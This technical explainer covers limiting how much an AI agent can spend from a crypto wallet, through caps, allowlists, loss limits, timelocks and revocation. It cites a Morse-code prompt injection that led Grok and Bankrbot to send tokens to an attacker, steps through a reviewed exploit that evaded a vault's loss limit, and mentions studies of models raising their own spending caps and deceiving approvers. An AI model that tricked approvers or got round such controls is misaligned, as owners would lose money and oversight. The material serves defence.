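A fixed total is the only rule in the table whose worst-case loss doesn't grow with the time it takes to detect a theft. The firm can combine it with a daily limit, for instance 5,000 USDC in total and 500 a day, by attaching both conditions to one MetaMask delegation. The agent can work for at least ten days before the firm has to renew the delegation, and even a theft that nobody notices for a year costs at most 5,000 USDC.

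### How caps add up

The formula covers one permission, but an owner may have granted several. Each Coinbase permission has its own running total, even if it differs from another only in its salt. If the firm has approved three permissions of 500 USDC a day each, the agent can take 1,500 USDC a day, and the maximum loss over 36 hours is 4,500 USDC.

A firm can create extra allowances by accident. Coinbase's development kit picks a random salt for each new permission, so a program that requests a fresh permission whenever it restarts, instead of looking for the existing one, creates another allowance each time the owner approves. The blockchain may not show every allowance, because an owner can approve a permission by signing it off-chain, and the spender can submit that signature later, along with the first withdrawal. The firm should therefore keep its own record of everything it has signed.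 MetaMask delegations need the same care, since they also have a salt and MetaMask's software looks up the remaining amount separately for each one.

Separate blockchains multiply exposure in the same way. Coinbase has put its manager at the same address on six main networks, including Ethereum and Base, but the copy on one network can't read the totals on another. A firm that keeps enough money on all six and allows 500 USDC a day on each can lose 3,000 USDC a day. Limits on different tokens also add up. MetaMask's condition for several tokens gives each its own amount and period, so an agent with limits of 500 USDC and 500 EURC can spend both. Only a rule that used prices could hold the two to a common total.

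The firm can use MetaMask's inheritance rule to set a joint limit for several agents on one chain. It grants a single delegation of 500 USDC a day to a second key of its own, then uses that key to pass permissions on to each agent. Every payment must satisfy the top delegation, so ten agents would share the 500 USDC instead of having 500 each. The second key could itself spend up to 500 USDC a day, so the firm should keep it off the machines that run the agents.

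With Coinbase's design, the possible loss also includes whatever the agent has withdrawn but not yet spent. Suppose the agent withdraws its full 500 USDC each day but spends only 200. After ten days its own address holds 3,000. A thief who then steals the key can take the 3,000 at once and up to 1,500 more before the firm reacts, for a total of up to 4,500. Revoking the permission doesn't protect the 3,000, because that money has already left the smart account. A programmer can easily cause this buildup by accident, because the development kit's withdrawal function takes the entire remaining allowance if no amount is specified. The unspent balance stays close to zero if the agent withdraws only the price of each purchase, at the time of the purchase.

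### Restricting recipients and functions

An allowlist, or list of permitted recipients, restricts who can receive the money, which a limit on the amount does not do. An allowlist would have stopped the transfer in which a prompt in Morse code led Grok and Bankrbot to send tokens to an attacker, unless the attacker's address was on the list.

MetaMask's "allowedTargets" condition cannot limit an agent's USDC payments to chosen recipients. It lists the addresses that the agent may call, but to pay a supplier in USDC, the agent calls the USDC contract and includes the supplier's address in the data it sends. The payment fails if the firm lists the supplier as a target, and the agent can pay anyone if the firm lists the USDC contract.

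To restrict the recipient, the firm has to check the data itself. A USDC transfer begins with four bytes that identify the function, followed by 32 bytes for the recipient and 32 for the amount. MetaMask's "allowedCalldata" condition requires the data from a given position onwards to match a given value, so the firm sets the position to 4 and the value to the supplier's address, padded to 32 bytes. MetaMask recommends this condition only for data of fixed length, which includes addresses but not text such as order descriptions.

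Each such condition allows only one recipient. If the firm attached two conditions with different suppliers, every payment would fail because none could match both. To pay several suppliers, the firm could write a custom condition that contains the whole list, or create a delegation for each supplier. Five delegations of 500 USDC a day would raise the total daily limit to 2,500 USDC. To keep the total at 500, the firm could divide that amount among the five delegations or place them all under a single delegation of 500 USDC a day.

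Coinbase's basic design can't restrict recipients, because the spender always receives the money. Coinbase has written an additional contract, SpendRouter, to separate the roles of spender and recipient. According to Cantina's *Coinbase*, a security review of the router, the router becomes the spender, and the permission's extraData field holds two addresses, one that may trigger payments and one that receives them. When the agent triggers a payment, the router withdraws the tokens and forwards them to the fixed recipient within one transaction. The review assumes that the user has checked both addresses before signing, since the code rejects an empty recipient but can't detect a wrong one. As each permission holds one recipient, five suppliers again need five permissions, and the total allowance is the sum of all five.

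Other designs make the list of recipients part of the permission. For accounts on the payments blockchain Tempo, the user approves a token, an amount, an expiry date and the contracts the key may call, and can add a list of recipients (Tempo, *Spend Permissions*).

The firm can also limit which functions the agent may call. If the agent can call only the USDC contract's transfer function, it can't set up a token approval that outlasts its own permission. MetaMask's "allowedMethods" condition sets this limit with a list of allowed functions.

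An allowlist still lets the agent waste money on approved suppliers. It also offers little protection if an approved address belongs to a marketplace that passes payments on to any seller. And it prevents the agent from buying from a supplier it has just discovered, though such purchases may be the reason for using an agent.

To let the agent pay new suppliers, the firm can split the allowance. It might permit 450 USDC a day to approved suppliers and 50 a day to anyone. The total is still 500, and the worst loss over 36 hours is still 1,500, but a thief could send only 150 of that to himself. The other 1,350 could go only to approved suppliers, which the firm can ask for a refund.

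### How tight to make the cap

A lower cap reduces the maximum loss but blocks more legitimate purchases. Suppose the agent spends up to 120 USDC on an ordinary day and once a month needs a dataset that costs 450. With a cap of 150 a day, the firm can lose 450 USDC in 36 hours, but the monthly purchase fails. Raising the cap to 500 allows the purchase but increases the possible loss over the same 36 hours to 1,500.

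The higher cap is worth the extra 1,050 USDC of exposure only if a serious failure is unlikely. If the firm puts the chance at 1 percent a month, the higher cap adds about 10 USDC a month in expected losses, which is less than the cost of an employee spending half an hour approving the dataset. At 10 percent it adds about 105 USDC a month, and the lower cap looks better. The firm has to guess the probability, and it should probably guess high if the agent reads messages from strangers.

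A refused payment can waste earlier purchases as well as delay the current one. An analysis that needs four datasets is useless if the agent buys three and then reaches its cap. The agent can avoid some of this waste by checking its allowance before it begins. Base provides a function that returns the remaining allowance, the start of the next period and whether the permission is still active. An agent with 90 USDC left and 200 USDC of data to buy can then wait for the reset instead of buying only part of what it needs.

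The firm could approve each payment by hand instead of setting a standing allowance. Permissions exist largely because people dislike doing this. Cantina's contest brief mentions the burden of signing in real time, and Tempo's guide calls a prompt for every transfer "noisy". Someone who receives forty requests a day may also stop reading them, so manual approval works best for payments that are rare and large.

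The monthly payment for the dataset is of this kind. The firm can leave the daily cap at 150 USDC and sign an additional delegation each month for a fixed total of 450 USDC, with the seller as the only recipient, a limit of one use and an expiry date a few days away. If a thief steals the key during those days, he can take at most 450 USDC for himself before the firm reacts, and the other 450 USDC can go only to the seller.

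## Capping trades, token approvals and borrowing

Suppose the firm also lets its agent swap USDC for ether and back, because some data sellers want payment in ether. The agent could lose most of the account through a long run of bad swaps, since a limit on payments to suppliers doesn't cover swaps. Token approvals and loans can also get around the limit, because an approval lets somebody else take money later and a loan can put money at risk without moving it.

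### Gross, net and loss caps

A gross cap limits the total that leaves the account, without subtracting what comes back. Under a gross cap of 500 USDC a day, the agent can lose at most 500 USDC a day, even if every swap returns nothing. But a single swap of 500 USDC uses up the day's allowance, however little it loses. The cap also has to cover any ether the agent buys. Otherwise, the agent could buy 500 USDC worth of ether a day for ten days and then send it all away at once.

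A net cap limits the value a trade sends out minus the value it brings back. Suppose the cap lets each trade lose up to 500 USDC but keeps no running total. The agent swaps its whole balance of 20,000 USDC at a 2 percent loss, which is 400 USDC and within the cap. If it keeps trading the whole balance at the same percentage loss, the next trade loses 392 USDC and each later one loses less, so none reaches the limit. After 50 trades the account holds 20,000 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 7,280 USDC. A thief who controlled the agent could make these trades on purpose and collect the losses by taking the other side of each one.

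A running total stops this, but if it is a net total, money that arrives for other reasons lets the agent lose more. If a customer pays 3,000 USDC into the account, the agent can lose 3,500 USDC that day.

A loss cap adds up the loss on each trade and never subtracts gains or deposits. Suppose the cap is 500 a day and the account holds 20,000. The first swap of the whole account passes because it loses only 400, and the second fails because it would bring the total loss to 792. An honest agent that loses 0.1% per trade could swap the whole account about 25 times a day under the same cap.

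Enzyme, which makes software for on-chain investment funds, offers a loss cap of this kind. The cap applies to total slippage, the value lost in trades, and the fund's owner sets the tolerance, such as 10 percent over seven days. According to Enzyme's specification, the running total falls at a constant rate, so the tolerance refills steadily, although Enzyme calls the seven days a rolling period. A manager who uses up the 10 percent on Monday gets back about 1.4 percentage points a day, so a dishonest manager could lose close to a fifth of the fund in a week.

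### Minimum output and balance checks

A swap instruction usually includes a minimum output, the least the trader will accept. If ether trades at 4,000 USDC, 500 USDC should buy 0.125 ETH, and a trader who tolerates 2 percent slippage sets the minimum at 0.1225 ETH. If the exchange can't deliver that much, the swap fails and the trader loses only the transaction fee. The minimum also limits what others can take through a sandwich attack, in which someone notices a pending swap, buys first to push the price up, and sells right after the swap goes through.

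The protection fails if whoever writes the instruction sets the minimum too low. Zellic's *Missing slippage limits allow front-running* describes a staking program that set the minimum to zero for every deposit and withdrawal. A manipulated agent could do the same, so the wallet has to check the minimum. Gauntlet, a firm that manages on-chain investments, has vaults in which an off-chain operator called the guardian submits the trades. Before a swap, a contract chosen by the vault's owner can compare the minimum with an oracle price and reject the trade if the minimum is too low.

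MetaMask has a condition that needs no oracle. The owner sets the minimum amount by which a balance must rise, such as 0.1225 ETH, and the transaction fails if it rises by less. This minimum stays fixed when prices change, so if ether falls to 3,000 USDC, the agent can still pay 500 USDC for 0.1225 ETH, which is then worth about 368 USDC. The condition therefore suits a single trade that the agent makes soon after the owner signs.

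A strict minimum makes more swaps fail, according to Enzyme's *Risks & Nuances*, and failed swaps can use up the spending cap. Privy, a signing service, counts spending when it signs a transaction and doesn't subtract it if the transaction fails. With a cap of 500 USDC in any 24 hours, two failed swaps of 250 USDC would leave the agent unable to spend until the next day.

Checking balances after a trade looks safer than trusting the stated minimum, because it measures what actually arrived. But it can credit one trade with the proceeds of another. Cantina's *aera-contracts-v3*, a security review of the code behind Gauntlet's vaults, describes how a guardian could use this to get around a daily loss limit:

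1. The guardian creates a token and asks the vault to swap 10 ether for DAI, a dollar stablecoin, by way of that token. The checking contract notes that the vault holds no DAI.
2. Midway through the swap, the guardian's token calls the vault and sets off a second, ordinary swap of 10 ether, which brings in about 26,000 DAI.
3. The first swap then finishes and returns almost nothing, because the guardian has put hardly any money into the pools along its route.
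4. The checking contract compares the vault's DAI with the zero it noted earlier, and credits the first swap with the 26,000.

The guardian can then withdraw nearly 10 ether from the pool it set up. In the reviewers' test, the contract recorded a loss of 407 DAI, but the vault had lost 26,568 DAI. An ordinary minimum-output rule might not have exposed the route, because an exchange may check the minimum only against the final amount. OpenZeppelin (2024) found that a router for Uniswap, a large on-chain exchange, does this for swaps that pass through several pools.

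The reviewers recommended calculating the loss before the trade, as the value of what the vault gives minus the minimum it will accept. This calculation doesn't use balances, so a second swap can't distort it. The developers fixed the fault, and the reviewers confirmed the fix.

The recommended method overstates losses because it assumes that every trade goes as badly as the agent permits. If the agent swaps 5,000 USDC with a tolerance of 1 percent, the rule counts 50 USDC against the loss cap even if the trade loses only 5. A cap of 500 USDC a day then allows ten such trades instead of a hundred. This seems acceptable because the agent can't falsify the loss figure, and it can make more trades by setting a tighter tolerance.

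### Token approvals

An exchange contract usually can't take USDC from an account until the account approves it as a spender. No money moves when the agent makes the approval, so a rule that counts only transfers doesn't count it.

An approval can outlast the session key that made it, because the spender's later withdrawal bypasses the account's checks. Suppose the agent approves a trading contract for 20,000 USDC on 30 November and its session key expires at midnight. On 5 December, an attacker who has found a fault in the trading contract can still withdraw the full 20,000. Revoking the session key doesn't cancel the approval, which the USDC contract stores separately. If the approval exceeds the balance, it also covers money that the firm deposits later.

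Circle counts the full amount of an approval against the agent's limit when the agent submits it. It doesn't count the withdrawal that follows, so each swap counts only once. Circle has little choice about the timing, since the approval is the last step it can refuse. An agent that approves 500 USDC and swaps only 200 has still used up 500 of its limit, so Circle advises approving only what each spender needs.

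Owners should confirm that Circle counts approvals toward the limit on their wallets. Circle's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), a set of instructions for AI agents, tells agents not to claim that the limit covers approvals unless someone has confirmed that it does.

Circle's list of permitted contracts limits which contracts the agent can call, but not which spenders it can approve. Once the USDC contract is on the list, the agent can approve anyone to spend the wallet's USDC. To prevent this, the owner has to add a rule restricting recipients, which Circle also applies to the spender in a USDC or EURC approval.

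A rule that tracks approvals also has to cover every way of granting one. Some tokens have a second function, "increaseAllowance", that raises an existing approval. Cantina's reviewers found that the vault code tracked only the ordinary approval function, and the developers then added "increaseAllowance".

Leaving no approvals behind is safer. Gauntlet's vaults can check after each operation that none remain, and cancel the whole transaction if one does. Under this rule, an agent can approve 500 USDC and swap exactly 500 in the same transaction, but it can't save fees by approving a month's trading in advance. For approvals that already exist, MetaMask offers a permission that can only revoke them. The firm could give this permission to a monitoring program that revokes any leftover approvals every night. A thief who stole that program's key could interrupt the agent's trading but couldn't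 take any money.

### Caps that depend on a price

Once the account holds ether as well as USDC, the firm has to decide which unit the cap uses. A cap of 0.125 ETH a day is worth 500 dollars when ether trades at 4,000, and 1,000 dollars when it trades at 8,000. The contract can enforce this cap without price data, but the firm's exposure in dollars changes with the price of ether.

A dollar cap keeps exposure steady only if the price oracle is right. Suppose the cap is $500 and the oracle still reports ether at $2,000 when it trades at $4,000. The account divides 500 by 2,000 and releases 0.25 ETH, which is worth $1,000. Reporting too high a price is only inconvenient. At a reported price of $8,000, the account would release just $250 worth of ether.

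The same stale price weakens the rule on minimum output. If the agent sells 0.125 ETH, the account values it at 250 USDC and, with a 2 percent tolerance, accepts as little as 245, although the ether is worth 500. A thief who notices the stale price can exploit both errors.

The account can take its price from several sources, for example by using the median of three, so that a single faulty or manipulated source can't move the cap far. But each additional source raises the fee on every payment, and three sources that all copy one exchange are little better than one. The account could also refuse to act when the sources disagree, but they are most likely to disagree when the price is moving fast.

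An age check rejects a price older than a set limit, such as an hour. Some oracles publish a new price only when the market has moved by a certain percentage or a fixed interval has passed. If the age limit is shorter than that interval, the account rejects ordinary payments in quiet markets. If the limit is a day, the market price may have doubled since the accepted price was published.

When no fresh price exists, the account can refuse the transaction or fall back on the last known price. Refusing protects the cap but stops the agent from trading. Feeds may also fail during a crash, when the agent might have good reason to sell or repay a loan. The firm can reduce the harm by requiring a price only for rules that use one. A payment in USDC can then go through under a plain USDC cap, and so can a repayment to an approved lender.

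Some assets have no reliable price. LOBSTAR was a few days old when Lobstar Wilde sent away its holding, so a dollar cap could have done little except block the transfer. Enzyme lets a fund's owner ban assets with poor price feeds, since holding them may make the fund's reported value wrong. For a firm that mostly buys data, the simplest approach is probably to hold almost everything in USDC, cap USDC directly, and keep a small, separately capped balance of ether.

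### Borrowing and leverage

On-chain lending programs generally require collateral worth more than the loan instead of checking the borrower's credit. If the collateral's value falls too far, they let others repay the loan and take the collateral, often at a discount, which is called liquidation. In an example from Gauntlet, a market allows liquidation once a loan exceeds 86 percent of the collateral's value.

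Suppose the agent posts ether worth 10,000 USDC in that market and borrows 8,000 USDC. Liquidation becomes possible when the ether is worth less than 8,000 ÷ 0.86, or about 9,300 USDC, which takes a fall of only 7 percent. If the agent also loses all the borrowed money and never repays it, the firm loses its ether. The lending program can't take other money from the firm's account, so even if the ether became worthless, the lender would bear the rest of the loss. The firm loses at most the 10,000 USDC it posted, as long as the agent can't post more.

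The agent can use loans to make a larger bet. It posts ether worth 500 USDC, borrows 400 against it, buys more ether, posts that, and repeats until it has 2,500 USDC of ether and owes 2,000. The firm still can't lose more than 500, but a 20 percent fall in ether is now enough to lose all of it. A gross cap of 500 dollars a day that covers both tokens would stop the agent after the first deposit, because purchases and further deposits would also count. A net cap would treat the borrowed 400 as income.

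Exchanges also offer leveraged positions directly. With 500 USDC as margin, the money that backs a position, and leverage of ten, the agent holds a position of 5,000 USDC. The exchange normally closes the position before losses exceed the margin, but if the price suddenly falls 30 percent, the loss could reach 1,500 USDC first. With isolated margin, only the 500 USDC backs this position, and the exchange or its other customers absorb the remaining 1,000. With cross margin, which is shared across the account, the exchange takes the other 1,000 from the firm's other funds in the account.

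Lending programs can create the same problem with deposits the firm already has. Suppose the firm once deposited 12,000 USDC to earn interest, in a program where all of an account's deposits back all of its loans. The agent can borrow ether worth 9,000 USDC against that deposit and send it to a stranger. A cap that counts only USDC would miss this, because no USDC leaves the account. The firm still owes the ether. If the price of ether rises, the debt grows in dollar terms until liquidation consumes the deposit. An owner who looked only at what the agent could transfer would miss this 12,000 USDC of exposure.

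The firm can avoid this by giving the agent a separate account for borrowing, with no other deposits in it. It can also block the agent from calling borrowing functions, which a purchasing agent is unlikely to need. A trading agent that has to borrow needs a rule that checks its debts after each action and rejects any action that brings the account too close to liquidation.

Enzyme lets a fund's owner restrict which kinds of outside position, such as a loan from the lending program Compound, each manager may open. Enzyme's *Known Risks & Mitigations* suggests limiting how far the price of a fund's shares may fall, for example by 5 percent over 24 hours. This limit can cover losses from debts as well as trades, if the share price includes both. But Enzyme also warns that a fund can't force money back from outside positions, so a manager could move money into them and hold it for ransom. The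 price limit might not stop this, because the share price wouldn't have to fall. Enzyme suggests ruling out such positions for managers whom investors don't trust at all.

Lending the firm's money also carries risk. Some lending vaults lower their share price at once when borrowers' collateral collapses and leaves loans unpaid. *Security Considerations When Integrating ERC-4626 Vaults* points out that depositors who withdraw at that moment take the loss even if it would have been temporary, and recommends setting a minimum on what a withdrawal pays out. The basic vault standard doesn't include this minimum, but an extension in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals adds it.

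### Rate limits on a hijacked operator

The Spark Liquidity Layer combines several of these limits on a very large scale. Spark, an on-chain lending project, uses it to move money among lending markets and exchanges, and says it has run without fault since November 2024. An off-chain program chooses the moves and submits them through a key with the "relayer" role. The program may not count as an agent, but Spark has the same problem as the firm, and it designs the limits assuming that an attacker fully controls the relayer.

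Spark keeps the money in one contract, and the relayer can move it only through a second contract that offers a fixed set of actions, such as depositing in a particular lending market. A third contract keeps a separate rate limit for each action and venue. If Spark's governance, the token holders who vote on its rules, has not set a limit, the contract treats it as zero and the action fails. The amount available at any moment is

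min(slope × time since the last update + amount left at the last update, maximum).

The limit on the relayer's swaps is an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum. With a maximum of 5 million and a refill rate, or slope, of 50 million a day, the relayer can swap 5 million at once and then has to wait 2.4 hours before it can swap another 5 million.

These amounts are enormous, but they limit how much the relayer can trade and not how much it can lose. A second limit controls the price. In January 2026 Spark's token holders approved trading in two pools of stablecoins on Uniswap, with no votes against. Spark (2026) estimated that a hijacked relayer could lose at most $90,000 in the first pool and $120,000 in the second, if recovery took 12 hours. The published limits reproduce both figures:

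| Pool and action | Maximum plus 12 hours' refill | Largest price deviation | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYUSD/USDS, deposits | 10 + 50 million | 0.1% | $60,000 |
| PYUSD/USDS, swaps | 5 + 25 million | 0.1% | $30,000 |
| USDT/USDS, deposits | 5 + 25 million | 0.2% | $60,000 |
| USDT/USDS, swaps | 5 + 25 million | 0.2% | $60,000 |

The table includes deposits because a deposit in such a pool is an offer to trade within a range of prices, and an attacker can accept it at the worst price in the range.

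The estimates depend on the coins staying close to a dollar. Spark measures deviation from a one-to-one rate, so the rule needs no oracle but doesn't react if a coin loses its value. If PYUSD fell to 95 cents, a hijacked relayer could offer 60 million USDS for PYUSD at nearly one to one, and the loss could approach $3 million. Each estimate also covers only one pool, but an attacker could use both at once, along with every other venue where the relayer can act.

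Spark sets each action's limit according to what that action can lose. It leaves withdrawals from its own lending market unlimited because they bring the money back. For Maple, a lender that may not be able to repay immediately, Spark proposed limiting withdrawals to 50 million at a time so that a fault couldn't create a huge queue of pending withdrawals. A low maximum can still allow large total transfers if it refills quickly. For transfers to Anchorage, a custodian outside the system, Spark proposed a maximum of 5 million but a refill of 250 million a day, so the full 5 million would become available again every 29 minutes.

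Spark also limits the interest rate on customers' savings. A separate role sets this rate, and anyone who misused that role could commit Spark to paying more than it earns. The contracts cap the rate at 10 percent for stablecoins. Assuming it earns 4.5 percent, Spark estimates the maximum loss at 0.0146 percent of those deposits a day, or about $146,000 for every billion dollars.

The record since 2024 shows that the system works in normal operation. It is weaker evidence about the limits, because they matter most when someone has hijacked the relayer and Spark reports no such case. Reviewers have found faults in closely related code. ChainSecurity's *Grove ALM Controller* covers a system that another team built from Spark's code, in which the check on maximum slippage for Uniswap trades didn't work until the developers fixed it. Without that check, the rate limit would have capped only the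 volume of trading, and losses could have been many times larger. In a review of a backup withdrawal route for Spark's savings vaults, ChainSecurity found that rate limits were the route's only technical bound, so its safety also depends on how conservatively governance sets them.

The firm could use the same two limits on a smaller scale. Suppose its agent can swap up to 2,000 USDC at once, from an allowance that refills at 4,000 a day, and the account rejects any swap that could lose more than 0.5 percent. In 36 hours, a hijacked agent could swap at most 8,000 USDC and lose at most 40, apart from fees. The gross cap of 500 USDC a day allows far less trading, but the agent could lose up to 1,500 over the same period. However, the 40 USDC limit depends on a reliable ether price and on code that checks slippage on every swap, while the gross cap requires neither.

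## Controlling who can change or revoke the cap

The firm's cap of 500 USDC a day restricts the agent's session key, but not the people who set the cap. A thief who gains their access can raise it to 20,000 USDC and empty the account in a single permitted payment, without finding a fault in the code.

### The powers above the cap

Several powers let their holders change or avoid the cap:

| Power | What its holder can do |
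|---|---|
| Owner's key | Pay anyone directly, or grant the agent a larger permission |
| Account recovery | Install a new owner's key, then use it |
| Contract upgrade | Replace the code that checks the cap |
| Policy administrator of a signing service | Rewrite the service's rules |
| Account or device that confirms changes | Approve a change that somebody else requested |

Many smart accounts support recovery from a lost key by letting the owner name colleagues or spare devices that can install a new one. An account that can be upgraded to fix faulty code keeps its address and money but runs code from a second contract, and whoever controls upgrades can point the account to a different contract. An account under EIP-7702 has a further weakness because it began as an ordinary account, and its original private key can still send payments that bypass the cap's code.

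Someone can also defeat a cap without changing it, by resetting the running total to zero after each payment. A contract protects its own total, but a signing service keeps the total in a database. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents' payments, therefore requires the system to store both the rules and the spending counters where the agent's software can't write to them.

A cap is only as secure as the easiest way to change it. Suppose a firm estimates that each year a thief has a 0.1 percent chance of gaining the owner's key and the same chance of gaining the power to upgrade the contract. Recovery needs only one employee's phone, so the firm puts the chance of a thief gaining that power at 5 percent. If the three risks are independent, the chance that a thief gains at least one power is 1 − 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.95, or about 5.2 percent. Eliminating the first two risks would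 lower it only to 5 percent, so the firm should secure recovery first.

### A sound arrangement

Four rules cover most of the danger:

1. The agent holds none of the powers in the table.
2. Either of two responsible people can reduce the cap alone, and the reduction takes effect at once.
3. An increase needs both people and takes effect only after a wait.
4. Every change sends both people an alert through a channel the agent can't reach.

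The first rule applies even if nobody has attacked the agent, because a cap can conflict with a task the owner has set. *I-HITL* (2026) tests whether models facing this conflict raise their own spending cap if they have access to the approval step. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* found that models good enough to write code were poor at judging when their work justified more spending on computing. Ramp sells spending controls, so it has an interest in that result.

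In Wang's design, the agent may request a change to its limits, but the system acts only on a message that the owner has signed, and an increase also requires the owner's fingerprint or another biometric check. Wang admits that the guarantee fails if the agent can reach the signing software without going through the policy check. His target of blocking at least 90 percent of unauthorised transactions is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

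The second and third rules treat reductions and increases differently because a mistaken reduction delays some purchases, while a mistaken increase can cost the firm the whole account.

An increase can take forms other than a larger amount. Changing 500 USDC a day to 500 an hour multiplies the allowance by 24. A later end date, a new recipient, another token or an additional permission also raises exposure. Shortening the wait or redirecting the alerts should count as an increase too, because it makes the next increase easier.

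The second person has to approve the same change as the first. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system for checking who may authorise a transaction. In one example, two people must approve the same hash of a payment request. The system then rechecks its rules, in case they have changed, and issues an authorisation that works once. If the firm used this method and an attacker changed a new cap from 2,000 USDC to 20,000 between the two approvals, each version would have only one of the two approvals it needs.

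Two approvals add little protection if the second person agrees to everything. Marino and Juels warn that agents might deceive people into approving requests without scrutiny. The second person should read the old and new terms from the contract itself, not from the agent's summary. An owner without a colleague can keep the second key on a separate device, which protects against theft of the first device but not against the owner's bad judgement.

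### Making the wait binding

Coinbase's permissions don't require a waiting period. According to Base, the smart account can approve a permission directly, or its owner can approve one with a signature. The firm could set the start time 48 hours ahead, which would leave time to correct a typing error, but a thief with the owner's key would choose an earlier start.

To restrict the thief as well, the firm can transfer the owner's power to a contract called a timelock, which publishes each proposed change and carries it out only after a set delay. The timelock has to delay the owner's ordinary payments as well as new permissions, because a thief who could send 20,000 USDC directly would not need to raise the agent's cap. Recovery and upgrades need the same delay.

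A timelock can also obstruct its owners. A thief who has one person's key may be able to cancel the firm's request to replace that key, just as the firm can cancel the thief's requests. To prepare for this, the firm can name a rescue address in advance, store its key offline, and let either person send the whole balance there immediately. A thief who used this power could only move the money to an address the firm controls.

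Nobody can edit a Coinbase permission, so to lower the cap from 500 USDC a day to 300, the firm has to revoke the old permission and approve a new one. The timelock could let the replacement skip the wait if no term is looser than before. But the new permission counts spending from zero, so on the day of the change the agent could spend 800 USDC, 500 under the old permission and 300 under the new one. Each further replacement would give the agent another allowance, so the timelock should allow only one replacement a day without a wait.

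### A 48-hour wait in practice

Suppose an employee asks at 10:00 on Monday to raise the cap from 500 to 2,000 USDC a day, because the agent needs a dataset that costs 1,800 USDC. The timelock publishes the request, and both people receive an alert. The second person approves it that afternoon, but the new cap doesn't take effect until 10:00 on Wednesday, and any attempt to buy the dataset before then fails.

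Suppose a thief has stolen the agent's key and both people's keys. At 18:00 on Friday he requests a cap of 20,000 USDC and approves it twice. He takes 500 USDC immediately and another 500 at midnight. If somebody reads the alert, cancels the request and revokes the agent's permission by noon on Saturday, the firm loses 1,000 USDC. If nobody reads it until 09:00 on Monday, the thief takes a third 500 at midnight on Saturday and the remaining 18,500 when the wait ends at 18:00 on Sunday.

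So the wait has to be longer than the longest time the firm might leave an alert unread. A 72-hour wait would end at 18:00 on Monday, nine hours after the staff return, and the firm would lose 2,000 USDC instead of 20,000. With somebody on call at weekends, the firm could keep the 48-hour wait. The alerts should come from a program on a machine that the agent can't reach. A daily message confirming that nothing has changed would let the staff notice if the alerts stopped.

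A longer wait makes urgent purchases harder. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), which concerns an agent's access to computer resources and not its money, describes a system in which the owner can approve a narrower increase when a request exceeds the agent's budget. The system logs the extra credit, restricts it to the approved resources and task, and cancels it when the approved access ends.

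The firm could let similar top-ups skip the wait if both people sign, the recipient is fixed and the total stays below 1,000 USDC a month. This exception could increase the firm's exposure by as much as 1,000 USDC, or 2,000 USDC if a theft continued from one month into the next.

### Revoking the permission

Revoking a Coinbase permission requires a transaction to the Spend Permission Manager. According to Base, this can come from either the smart account that granted the permission or the spender, which here is the agent's own key. Letting the agent revoke is safe because it can only give up its own authority. It is also useful if a signing service holds the session key, since a monitoring program could have the service revoke the permission at night without waiting for someone with the owner's authority.

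Revocation is permanent. If a firm revokes a permission because of a false alarm, it has to approve a new one, with a different salt if all the other terms are the same. A firm whose timelock delays every new permission would lose the agent's services for 48 hours, and might hesitate to revoke when it should. The exception for replacements with equal or tighter terms reduces that disruption.

A revocation takes effect when the network includes it in a block. Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds, so the delay is usually under a minute if the sender offers a sufficient fee. The delay can be much longer if the sender has run out of ether or if a bundler fails to deliver the request. Keeping some ether at an address that can revoke without a bundler reduces both risks. The firm must revoke each permission on each blockchain separately, so revoking three permissions on each of six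 networks takes eighteen transactions.

Until a revocation takes effect, the agent can spend whatever remains of its allowance. If it has spent 120 USDC today, it can still spend 380, or 880 if midnight passes first. A thief can watch for the revocation among the network's pending transactions and offer a higher fee to have their withdrawal processed first. The firm can make this harder by submitting the revocation through a private service, which keeps it out of public view until a block includes it.

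Afterwards the firm should check the manager's record of revoked permissions. It shouldn't rely on the function that reports spending in the current period, because that function doesn't check whether anyone has revoked the permission.

### What revocation leaves behind

Revocation doesn't cancel token approvals or recover money that the agent has already withdrawn to its own address. The firm should therefore keep its copy of the agent's key until it has moved that money.

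Open positions also remain after revocation, and they can become more dangerous because the agent can no longer manage them. If the price of a loan's collateral then falls, a person has to repay the loan or add collateral. If the timelock delays that payment by 48 hours, it may come too late. The firm can avoid this delay by approving, in advance, a separate permission that only allows repaying loans and returning collateral to the account. It should give that permission to a different key so that a thief with the agent's key can't use it.

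Contracts that the agent has deployed also keep running after revocation. Marino and Juels describe a contract that pays a bounty to whoever meets its conditions, perhaps long after the agent that published it has been shut down. Revocation stops the agent from adding money through the smart account but doesn't return what the contract already holds.

### Stop functions in contracts that agents deploy

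Marino and Juels propose research on stop functions, which they call kill switches, for contracts that agents deploy. A contract's code usually can't be changed after deployment, so whoever writes the contract has to include the stop function from the start. A simple version stores a setting for whether the contract is active, checks it before each action, and lets a named address change it.

An agent might leave the function out by mistake, or because an attacker told it to. The firm could allow the agent to publish only copies of an approved template, but a smart account can enforce this only on requests that pass through it. An agent that holds its session key can publish any contract from that key's own address, as long as the address has enough ether for the fee. If a signing service held the key instead, it could refuse to sign such a transaction.

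A stop function also makes its holder a point of failure. Suppose the agent publishes a contract that holds 5,000 USDC and pays people to label data. A thief who steals the stop key can halt everyone's pay and demand a ransom. The firm could also halt the contract after receiving the work. If the firm loses the key, nobody can stop the contract. The workers may have trusted an unknown agent only because the contract guaranteed their pay. With a stop function, they also have to trust the keyholder.

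The firm can limit these risks by requiring two people to approve any use of the stop function, and by letting the function block new jobs but not payments that workers have already earned. However, a function that can't block payments is useless when the fault is in the payment code. A fixed end date or a ceiling on deposits needs no keyholder, but it only limits the damage and can't be triggered when somebody finds a fault.

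The case for a stop function is strongest when a contract takes money from strangers, as in Marino and Juels's example of a pyramid scheme. Wrongly halting such a contract would do much less harm than a fraud that nobody could stop, as long as people could still withdraw their money. For the purchasing agent, it is simpler to forbid it from publishing contracts.

Marino and Juels want to limit such controls to agents, because blockchain users would probably resist wider ones. But they also argue that an address often doesn't reveal whether an agent or a person controls it, so only those who already know they are dealing with an agent, such as its owner or wallet provider, could apply the rule reliably.

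### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

EU law already requires a way to stop some smart contracts. Article 36 of the Data Act, a regulation on access to data, covers only smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it applies to vendors of applications that use such contracts and to anyone whose work involves deploying them for others. They must provide a way to safely terminate or interrupt the smart contract, robust access controls, and an archive of the code and transaction data. The smart contract must also match the underlying agreement.

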